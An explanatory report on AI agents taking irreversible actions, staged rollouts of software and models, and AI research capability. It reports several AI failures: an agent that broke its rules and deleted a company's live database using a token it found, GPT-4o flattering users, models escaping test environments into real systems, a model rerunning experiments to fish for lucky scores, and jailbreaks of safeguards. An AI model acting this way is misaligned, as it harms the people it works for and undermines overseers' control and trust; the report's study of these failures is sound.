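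Wu and Hilton suggest testing a model on a range of inputs so wide that every input it could receive has some chance of appearing. This might expose a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. But with such a wide range, any particular input would be extremely unlikely, so the method would have to estimate probabilities far smaller than researchers can yet estimate reliably, even in models with only four layers.

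## AI agents on live systems: mistakes that cannot be undone

A chatbot's wrong answer usually does harm only if someone acts on it, but an AI agent can act by itself. It is a language model connected to tools that let it run code, change files or send messages. Repeatedly testing a system and fixing its mistakes works less well when a single mistake can be permanent.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted PocketOS's live database. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, gives the sequence of events.

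The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate version of the system used for testing, when it found that some login credentials did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume (a unit of storage) at the hosting company Railway. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to send Railway a single deletion command. The volume held the live database, and Railway kept the volume's backups inside it, so the command deleted both in nine seconds.

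PocketOS's newest usable backup was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild the records from payments, calendars and emails.

Railway recovered the data about two days after the deletion, "apparently in full", according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive both said the recovery took 30 minutes once they were in contact. Railway had kept separate disaster backups at another site, as its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, but the deletion had made the backups look unavailable.

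The agent could have avoided the error by checking what the volume contained or asking Crane. Its instructions also prohibited running destructive commands unless the user requested them. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A language model writes such an explanation after the event, so it is weak evidence of the cause, but it fits what happened.

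A more careful agent would have been less likely to make this mistake, but careful people make it too. Eleven days earlier, another Railway customer had two volumes and deleted the wrong one with the same command, as antjanlaban (2026) recounts in *Postgress volume lost*. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

The mistake was so serious because PocketOS had no working way to undo it. If the agent had deleted the volume through Railway's website, PocketOS would have had 48 hours to reverse the deletion. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete volumes. He blames Railway for not offering more limited tokens. Abdelwahab says Railway did offer them, but admits that it had made the most powerful kind the easiest to create. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to commands like the one the agent sent.

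The new delay protects only against some kinds of deletion. Soon afterwards, another customer lost business data to a command run inside a database and asked Railway for the same help. According to a reply in the forum thread, docrocket-mad's *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, Railway could restore a deleted volume but could not undo a command run inside a database that was still working. The customer had to try to rebuild the data from the database's log of changes.

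### How often agents take irreversible actions

The Information describes a case before PocketOS in which a service from the coding company Replit deleted the contents of a customer's database without permission. Individual cases like these do not show how often agents do things that nobody can reverse.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of agents' tool calls could not be undone. Tool calls are single actions, such as running a command or sending an email. The researchers randomly sampled 998,481 calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's public interface in late 2025 and early 2026, and Claude classified each one from its context. Claude also judged that 73% of the calls had a person involved in some way, which Anthropic treats as an upper bound.

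A rate of 0.8% is 1 action in 125. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, an agent that made 100 calls would have a 55% chance of taking at least one. In practice they are probably concentrated in certain jobs, such as writing to customers. The 0.8% includes all irreversible actions, and most of them are harmless, such as sending a correct email.

Anthropic acknowledges several limitations. The researchers often could not tell whether an action was real or part of a test. They looked at calls one at a time, so they would have missed a series of minor changes that together did permanent damage. For privacy reasons, they could not read the calls to check Claude's classifications, but they compared the classifications with internal data where possible. The sample covers only Anthropic's models, and nearly half of it comes from software engineering, where people usually keep old versions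 of their work.

A tool call may also not show whether its effects can be undone. The command that deleted PocketOS's volume would look the same today, even though Railway would now hold the deletion for 48 hours. Claude would have to know how Railway handles deletions to classify the command correctly.

### What it takes to undo an action

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes of action, based on how well someone could recover from them.

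| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changes | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify someone |
| R2, compensable | A known further step that leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget agreed in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Help from a person or an outside process, or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
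| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the action or make up for it | Never act alone |

A system can be restored exactly only if there is a complete record of its earlier state, the agent or whoever it acts for can put that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it. PocketOS met only the first condition, thanks to Railway's disaster backups. Only Railway could reach those backups, and restoring the bookings could not undo the disruption that Saturday, when people turned up for cars and the rental companies had no record of their reservations.

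Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use, and put 62% in R0 and 21% in R4. The R4 share is far higher than Anthropic's 0.8%, but it is a share of tools, not of how often agents use them. An agent may read hundreds of files for every message it sends. Waghmare and Sufi also classify each tool by the most serious effect it can have.

Undoing a change can itself destroy work. In one set of tests, a program changed a file, someone else then edited it, and the program restored its saved copy of the original. This erased the later edit in all eight tests. A more careful method, which merged the changes, kept the later edit if it was in a different paragraph. If both edits changed the same line, the method left the file as it was for a person to resolve.

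The classification is still a draft that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with AI assistance. Sufi reviewed a sample of 148 ratings, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches. Only 75 of the resulting ratings matched the draft, and 67 put the tool in a more serious class. Waghmare and Sufi say that this review was not an independent check and that they have not shown that their system reduces harm.

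They also applied their rules to 2,158 recorded runs of an older Claude model, to see when the agent would have had to stop and ask. Some of these runs contained planted instructions meant to hijack the agent. In 29 of them, Waghmare and Sufi could identify the harmful action that followed, and their rules would have paused all 29. A simpler rule, which makes the agent ask before any change, would have paused 18. The entire advantage came from treating web browsing as a possible way to leak data.

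In the 1,209 ordinary runs, the finer classification would have required 1,904 approvals and the simpler rule 1,895, so it did not reduce the number of questions. Someone who has to answer many routine questions may start approving them without much thought, or turn them off. Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often. Interrupting works when a long task is slowly going wrong, but it is unlikely to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds.

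### Learning when a mistake is permanent

Most theories of how an agent learns assume that it can recover from its mistakes. In these theories, an agent's regret is how much less reward it collects than it would have by following the best available rule. A typical guarantee is that regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average regret per step approaches zero. Suppose each mistake adds one unit of regret, and regret after T steps is at most √T. The agent could then make 1,000 mistakes in a million steps, for an average regret of 0.001. That is a good result if the agent can recover from every mistake, but not if one of them deletes the only copy of a company's records.

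Another common standard is asymptotic optimality, which an agent meets if it eventually does as well as possible from its current position. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent stuck in a trap meets this standard, because no other behaviour would do better from there. To meet it in every computable world, an agent must never stop retesting actions that look bad, in case one of them has become the best. As a result, such an agent almost always ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

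An agent that can ask a mentor does not have to learn everything by trial and error. In the 2024 model by Plaut and colleagues, it tries to maximize its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. If μₜ is the chance of avoiding it at step t, given that none has happened before, the overall chance is the product

μ₁ × μ₂ × ... × μ_T

If an agent has a small risk q of making an irreversible mistake at each step, its chance of getting through T steps without one is close to e^(−qT), which depends only on the risk per step multiplied by the number of steps. An agent with a tenth of the risk per step is therefore no safer overall if it takes ten times as many steps. With a 1% risk per step, the chance of getting through 100 steps is about 37%, and with a 0.1% risk, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps is about the same. To have a 99% chance of getting through 1,000 steps, an agent would need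 a risk of only about 1 in 100,000 per step.

The agent never sees these probabilities. It could survive a step with a 10% chance of catastrophe and get no sign that the step was dangerous, so in this model it learns only from the mentor's answers.

Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent must in general keep asking or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. They divide the possible situations into many sections, each with one action that is completely safe and one that carries a small risk. Knowing which action is safe in one section doesn't help the agent work out which is safe in another.

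Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 10,000 sections and the agent takes a million steps but asks its mentor only 1,000 questions. That leaves at least 9,000 sections where it has never asked and can only guess. Each wrong guess carries a risk of catastrophe of at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average. But the agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is only about 1 in 80,000, whereas the mentor would have been completely safe.

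### When asking can become rare

Asking can become rare under two conditions. For the first, let m(x) be the mentor's action in situation x. Then for any other situation x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

where L is a constant. In words, if the agent copies what the mentor did in a similar situation, its risk is close to the mentor's. The second condition is that the mentor's behaviour follows some rule from a known set, and that the set is simple enough for the agent to learn the rule from examples.

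The agent starts with many candidate rules for what the mentor would do. At random times, it asks the mentor what to do and gives less weight to the rules that predicted the wrong answer. Before acting on a prediction, it looks for a similar situation in which the mentor chose the same action. If it finds none close enough, it asks the mentor. The random questions limit the number of wrong actions and the check for unfamiliar situations limits the risk from each one, which together bring the agent's overall risk close to the mentor's.

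An agent can avoid catastrophe without achieving anything. In a 2025 extension, Plaut and colleagues prove that the same approach can also earn nearly as much reward per step as the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. An agent that ruins its prospects on the first step would therefore fall short of this standard, even if it acted as well as possible afterwards. The proof relies on the safety guarantee holding for any definition of catastrophe that meets the similarity condition, so the guarantee also limits how far the agent can drift into situations worse than those the mentor would have reached.

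The number of questions can still be very large. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the bound on questions grows with the number of steps T as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

Ignoring constant factors, the agent would need to ask at most about 32,000 questions in a million steps if n is 1, about 530,000 if n is 10 and about 930,000 if n is 100. It might need fewer, but the bound guarantees little for anything as complicated as a company's computer network. Plaut and colleagues accept this and suggest that giving the agent examples at the start could help a lot. Language models start with a great deal of knowledge from training, so they may need far fewer questions than an agent that starts with none.

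The method also requires the agent to measure similarity correctly, which Plaut and colleagues call a major open problem. In the PocketOS case, the command to delete a live volume looks much like the command to delete a staging volume, but the consequences are completely different. According to Anthropic, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It therefore seems able to detect some of its own uncertainty, but Anthropic cautions that it may not be stopping at the right moments. PocketOS's agent should have stopped to ask during a routine task.

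Cohen and colleagues designed a different agent, Mentee, which hands control to a mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. Because there is only a limited amount to learn, it gradually stops needing the mentor. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor, and in a small simulated world with a weak mentor, it did better. But Mentee has to weigh every possible explanation of its world, which Plaut and colleagues avoided because it is impractical in complex environments.

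### When the mentor doesn't know either

If the mentor has only a 50% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the 2024 paper's guarantee is only that the agent's chance will be close to 50%. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use such an agent. This is a serious limitation for superhuman AI, because its human mentors would know less about the task than it does.

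A mentor may also give a bad answer because the question leaves something out. Crane did not know that the token could delete live data, or that Railway kept the backups in the same volume. If the agent had asked only whether it could delete an unneeded staging volume, Crane might have agreed. A better question would have included what the volume contained and whether any other copy existed. A more capable agent could find out such facts before asking, so the mentor would not need to know them already, but this works only if the facts can be found out.

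When nobody can tell whether an action is safe, the agent can sometimes make it reversible first. Suppose an untried repair to a database has a 90% chance of saving $10,000 and a 10% chance of destroying data worth $200,000. The repair loses $11,000 on average, so the agent should leave the database alone. If the agent could first test the repair on a copy for $1,000, and the test reliably showed what would happen, it could repair the real database only when the test succeeded and gain $8,000 on average. The test is valuable even if the agent already knew the exact odds. For software with many users, the agent could also release the change to a few of them first.

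A delay like Railway's protects even against dangers nobody foresaw, provided someone notices the mistake in time. Plaut and colleagues also suggest that agents might learn from bad experiences that fall short of catastrophe, as people become more careful about food after food poisoning. Their theory does not yet cover such learning, which would work only if minor accidents had much the same causes as major ones.

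Some actions cannot be tested first or delayed. If an agent sends people a confidential document, the company cannot make them forget it. Waiting for a better answer can also do permanent harm. For example, an agent defending a hospital's network might be able to stop a spreading attack by shutting down equipment that patients may need. If nobody can find out in time whether the attack or the shutdown would harm more patients, the agent could use what it knows as well as possible and still choose wrongly.

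## Software updates and AI model releases: what a staged rollout can catch

In a staged rollout, a software company releases an update to a small group first, and to more people only if no harm appears. This limits the damage from mistakes that the company's tests missed. Engineers call the first group a canary, after the birds that miners once took underground to detect poisonous gas. A staged rollout would have stopped a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in 2024, but it did not stop a faulty ChatGPT update in 2025, which OpenAI had first tried on a small number of users.

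### The CrowdStrike crash

CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches computers for signs of an attack, using detection rules that the company sends over the internet. On 19 July 2024, the company sent a faulty set of rules to all customers at once, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The computers kept restarting, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

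CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. The definition of a new type of rule listed 21 pieces of information to check, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. This did no harm as long as every rule accepted any value for the 21st item, because the software then never tried to read it. One of the July rules required a specific value, so the software tried to read the 21st item, went past the end of its list into invalid memory, and crashed. Windows crashed too, because Falcon runs inside its core.

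Several checks had missed the mismatch. The automated tests all used the wildcard, and the program that inspected new rules before release assumed that 21 items would be available. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) adds that the success of four earlier rules of the same type gave the company confidence in the next ones. But none of the four had used the 21st item, so they hadn't shown that a rule could use it safely.

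Sending the rules to a very small group first would have revealed the fault. Even if only half of the computers that received them had crashed within an hour, a group of ten would have included at least one crash 99.9% of the time. CrowdStrike already released the Falcon program itself in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, but it skipped those steps for the detection rules. The rules were meant to respond quickly to new attacks, but an hour's wait would have done little harm compared with the crashes.

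CrowdStrike withdrew the rules after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received them but did not repair the others. On 29 July, ten days later, the company reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online.

Better reasoning could also have prevented the crash, since anyone who compared the definition with the software would have seen that one had 21 inputs and the other had 20. CrowdStrike wrote an automatic check for this on the day of the crash. It also introduced staged releases for detection rules, with a waiting period after each stage. Staging works even when nobody has thought to make the comparison.

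### The chatbot that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. AI researchers call this approval-seeking sycophancy. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores used to train the model. People sometimes give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

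OpenAI had more warning than CrowdStrike. Its tests on prepared prompts looked good, and users in the small trial seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured it. The company relied on the favourable measurements over a few testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

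A larger trial would probably not have helped, because it would have measured more precisely how many people liked the update, when OpenAI needed to know whether the update was good for them. If 55% of people prefer the flattering version, a trial with 1,000 users measures that preference to within about 3 percentage points, and one with 100,000 users to within about 0.3.

By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and other signals had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults. Restoring the old model could not undo anything people had already done on the new one's advice.

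A superhuman AI could probably have caught this error by reading the trial conversations instead of counting the ratings. It might also have predicted the problem, since training a model to win approval is an obvious way to make it flatter users. OpenAI's staff could have done both, so the error was avoidable.

### How many users, and for how long?

Google's *Canarying Releases* lists three requirements for a staged rollout: the company must be able to release a change to only some users, judge whether it is good or bad, and use that judgement to decide whether to continue. CrowdStrike did none of this for its detection rules. OpenAI met all three requirements, but the measurements it used to judge its update didn't detect the flattery.

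The first group has to be large enough to include the failure. If an update fails for one user in 10,000, the chance that a group of n users includes at least one failure is

1 − 0.9999ⁿ

Suppose an update fails for one user in 10,000. If the company releases it to 1,000 users, the chance of at least one failure is only 9.5%, so the company would probably see nothing wrong. With 100,000 users, it should expect about ten failures, and the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 22,000. If it stops the rollout at that stage, it will have harmed about ten people, compared with about 50,000 if it had sent the update straight to 500 million users.

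Someone also has to notice the ten failures. If one user in 1,000 has a similar problem for other reasons, a group of 100,000 will report about 100 problems without the update, and that number varies by about ten from chance alone, so ten more would not stand out. With 900,000 users, the update would add 90 problems to the usual 900, which is three times the typical variation of 30. A more capable analyst could detect the failures in the smaller group by reading the reports and seeing that ten had the same unusual cause.

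Companies usually enlarge the group in steps. In Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?*, the first group uses the new version for a few hours to a day, long enough to reveal a fivefold rise in crashes. The release then goes to 10%, 50% and finally all users, and the larger groups reveal smaller differences.

New Relic, which sells monitoring software, passes on a Google engineer's account of the trade-offs in a staged rollout. Waiting longer gives better data but delays the release. A larger first group is more representative, but a bad update harms more people. Measuring more things catches more faults but also causes more false alarms. For example, if a company watches 20 independent measurements, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless update will cause at least one false alarm 64% of the time.

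Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation service Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents. That is a large benefit for a simple precaution, but preventing the rest would require other methods.

### Harms that a small group won't reveal

Some harms take longer to appear than a company is willing to wait. If a release reaches everyone in three days but the harm takes 30 days to develop, all users will have had the update for at least 27 days when the first group shows signs of harm. The drug trial in Rennes failed in a similar way, because the danger appeared only after several daily doses. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's admission that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A person might enjoy a flattering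 chatbot for weeks before their trust in it leads to a bad decision.

Other harms appear only when nearly everyone has the update. Suppose a navigation app shows 1% of drivers a short cut through a side street. They arrive five minutes sooner, so the trial is a success. When the app shows the short cut to everyone, the street jams. The trial's measurements were accurate, but they were taken when few cars were using the street. A good traffic simulation could have predicted the jam, and a superhuman AI might think to run one. It would be harder to simulate how millions of people will respond to a new kind of AI model, or what criminals will try once a model is worth attacking.

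A rollout of any size and length will also miss a harm that nobody measures. For example, users' ratings of a chatbot do not include the views of people who receive scam messages written with its help. A superhuman AI could suggest measurements that people had overlooked, but a harm that takes six months to develop and has no early signs still cannot be observed for six months.

### Restricted releases in 2026

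AI developers now often restrict access to their strongest models at first, largely because they fear people will use them to break into computers. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 150 organisations a preview of its model Mythos, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026). In June it released another model, Fable 5, to the public but kept Mythos 5 restricted.

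Later that month, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the US government's request. McNeal (2026) reports in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* that OpenAI's chief executive told staff the government would approve access "customer by customer". In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to businesses first. Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* that it was OpenAI's first model to reach what the company calls the "critical" level of hacking ability.

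Restricting a model to trusted partners keeps it away from most criminals and can give defenders time to fix weaknesses. But trusted partners are the people least likely to misuse the model, so months without misuse are weak evidence about what will happen when anyone can use it.

Even thorough testing before release may not settle whether a model is safe to release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that government and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a trick that broadly disables them. On 12 June the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a narrower jailbreak. It considered the weaknesses found with this technique minor, but it had to cut off every customer to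 comply with the order.

Both models returned on 1 July. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new filter in Fable 5 blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic could withdraw the models because they run on computers it controls. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or if someone steals them, the developer cannot recall the copies.

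A staged release also comes too late if the model does harm inside the company. In the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others escaped from internal test environments, and some broke into real systems while pursuing an objective, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Anthropic has since limited its employees' use of one new model while it strengthened its monitoring, and has given outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. But in September it reportedly left Britain's AI Security Institute out of pre-release testing for the first time (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

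### Anthropic's decision to wait

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two delays that apply before a model reaches any customer. The company had postponed pretraining its next model, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge amount of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will also wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the postponement and that Anthropic will extend it if necessary.

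Amodei wants to use the extra weeks to improve the new model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic has moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related work.

The six-week postponement will probably slow AI progress by much less than six weeks, because other research continues. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives a model-based estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that dangerous capabilities will arrive a median of only two to three days later. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

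The 14-day wait could matter more, because it applies to every new generation. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) supposes that six generations remain before AI reaches a decisive level. If all research stopped during each wait, the total delay would be 84 days. But researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate that 14-day waits would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their result doesn't independently support that project's other forecasts.

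Amodei wants to slow down so that work on preventing harm has time to catch up with what the models can do. Two weeks is longer than the weekend it took OpenAI to recognise the flattery, and testers may find similarly obvious faults in that time, though they are less likely to find faults that take longer to appear. The wait also keeps the model out of the research that Amodei worries about, so evidence of how it behaves there will have to come from tests. Lifland sees some value in Anthropic practising the procedure before it needs a longer wait.

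Häggström thinks the promise is far too weak. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to 85 when the driver should stop. Others doubt the postponement is real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asks whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway.

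The main argument against a long wait is that competitors might not wait. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post argues that if a careful company has an 80% chance of a good outcome and its rivals have 60%, the careful company makes things worse by dropping out.

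With the same numbers, a shorter delay can be worthwhile. If waiting raised the careful company's chance from 80% to 82%, it would be worth doing as long as the added risk of a rival getting there first stayed below about 9%. Nobody knows how much waiting would change either probability. Lifland argues that making the risk from AI very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and therefore wants an international agreement to slow down. If such an agreement held, waiting would no longer give rivals an advantage.

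## AI in research: whether better systems get less familiar problems

A staged rollout controls who can use a new AI model, but the users choose its tasks. They tend to give it a task when they think it is likely enough to succeed, so a more capable model gets tasks that nobody gave its predecessor. Some of those tasks are unfamiliar problems, for which data may not exist and past experience may not apply. A new model can therefore be better at every kind of task and still fail about as often as the last one.

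### How the mix of tasks changes the failure rate

Suppose success at a task is worth b to the person assigning it, failure costs them c, and the chance of success is p. Handing the task over pays if p × b is greater than (1 − p) × c, which means that p must be above

c / (b + c)

If a failure does four times as much harm as a success does good, people should give AI only tasks with a better than 80% chance of success.

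In an invented example, an old system fails on 5% of familiar tasks and 25% of unfamiliar ones. People give it 1,000 familiar tasks and do the unfamiliar ones themselves. A new system fails on 2% of familiar tasks and 15% of unfamiliar ones. Its 85% success rate on unfamiliar tasks is above the 80% threshold, so people give it 300 of those as well.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 50 failures in 1,000 (5%) | 20 failures in 1,000 (2%) |
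| Unfamiliar tasks | None assigned | 45 failures in 300 (15%) |
| All assigned tasks | 50 failures in 1,000 (5%) | 65 failures in 1,300 (5%) |

The new system is better at both kinds of task, but its overall failure rate is the same, so someone who saw only that rate might conclude that AI had stopped improving. The causes of failure have changed, though. Suppose that 1% of familiar tasks and 10% of unfamiliar ones would fail however intelligent the system was, because of chance or missing data. Then 10 of the old system's 50 failures were unavoidable, compared with 40 of the new system's 65.

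The result depends on how much unfamiliar work people hand over. With 100 unfamiliar tasks instead of 300, the overall failure rate would fall to 3.2%.

### What people ask AI to do

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. The researchers estimated what each task would cost on a freelance marketplace and found that the typical task's value rose by about 25%. Value rose within each main kind of coding work, by 43% for building software and 32% for fixing it. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the combined share for writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20%.

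A task's value is an imperfect sign of how new it is. Freelancers charge for time and skill, so converting 200 old reports to a new format can cost more than testing a new idea with a ten-line program. The value estimates are also coarse, and Anthropic uses them mainly to compare tasks over time.

The same study contains some evidence that improvement outpaced the change in the mix of tasks. In sessions that produced code, success rates rose over the seven months even as the tasks became more valuable. But an AI model judged success by reading the transcripts, which do not show whether anyone later used the code. The study also left out sessions with no person taking part, which make up a substantial share of use.

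The length of the tasks that AI can complete has grown much faster than their estimated value. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. *Automating AI Research* (2026), an issue of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, puts this time at about 30 seconds for the leading model of 2022, 40 minutes for that of 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

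METR's figures measure what AI can do, which may differ from what people ask it to do. A long task can also be familiar. According to Anthropic, Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but Andrew Wiles had already published a proof in 1995.

The unsolved problems that people now give to the strongest models provide clearer evidence of novelty. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists two open problems in theoretical physics among those that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has solved. Such successes do not show how often AI solves the open problems people give it, because few people publish failed attempts.

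### New problems with a fast check

In mathematics, a program called a proof checker can test every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, which Claude used for Fermat's Last Theorem. This makes it much safer to give an AI an unfamiliar problem. If Claude tries a step that doesn't work, the checker rejects it and only time is lost. Mathematicians also don't have to wait for data, because a proof depends only on axioms and logic. An open problem may be extremely hard, but not because of chance, missing data or irreversible actions.

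Programmers can often get fast feedback too. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents had up to 12 hours to improve working scientific programs. On hidden tests, Claude Opus 5.5 beat expert solutions in 86 of 100 tasks.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested whether AI can also choose good experiments. They wrote eight new AI research tasks, on subjects such as selecting training data, and recruited 24 experts. On each task, an expert or an AI model decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did all the programming. Each attempt could use one advanced chip for 40 hours.

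Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert attempt on each task, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. Opus 5.5 refused one task, but leaving that task out for everyone hardly changed the result.

Each task had a clear score that researchers could check within minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54 times. With only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant. The experts could see their scores, so 0.54 probably understates how the model would compare with experts under the same conditions.

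None of the 540 classified AI submissions contained a component that was new to the literature, and none of the experts' submissions did either. Models were worse than experts at judging whether a result was significant. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

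Jaffe and Sherburn also measured how well models could predict an experiment's score without running it. They expressed each error as a fraction of the typical change from one score to the next. Predicting that each score would match the previous one gave an average error of 0.61. To estimate the irreducible error, they ran 24 experiments nine times each with different random choices, and found that even a predictor that knew every experiment's average result would have an error of at least 0.21. Models have closed about half the gap between 0.61 and 0.21, and the trend suggests they will have closed 90% of it by October 2030.

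That trend may not continue, because the figure of 0.21 includes only the error due to chance. If nobody can work out an experiment's average result without running it, missing data will keep the models' error above 0.21.

### Research without a reliable check

AI has done much worse when researchers set it less clearly defined problems. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, a group that studies AI progress, asked two models to invent a better training method. They compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. With 3,000 hours of chip time each, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Newer models that had probably read about the human method also failed to match it.

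The models had a score to work towards, but it was noisy. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from lucky results. In its notes, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". This would not work with a proof checker, because a faulty proof fails every time it is checked.

The comparison was demanding, since it covered a single method that researchers had published because it worked. Many human teams with the same budget would probably have failed too.

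Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set a task with no score. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days for each, and $3,000 to spend on the model. The papers' human authors then graded the agents' work as conference submissions, giving one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

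The agents did all the programming and ran hundreds of experiments, but abandoned promising ideas after small tests. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and raised many of the objections that the authors later made. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats, and spent less than half of their money.

Most of these errors were avoidable. The agents had useful criticism and the means to act on it, so better judgement could have improved both papers without a new source of data. The study covers only two questions, and the graders knew AI had written the papers. But in a second test on one of the questions, GPT-5.6 Sol ran into nearly all the same problems.

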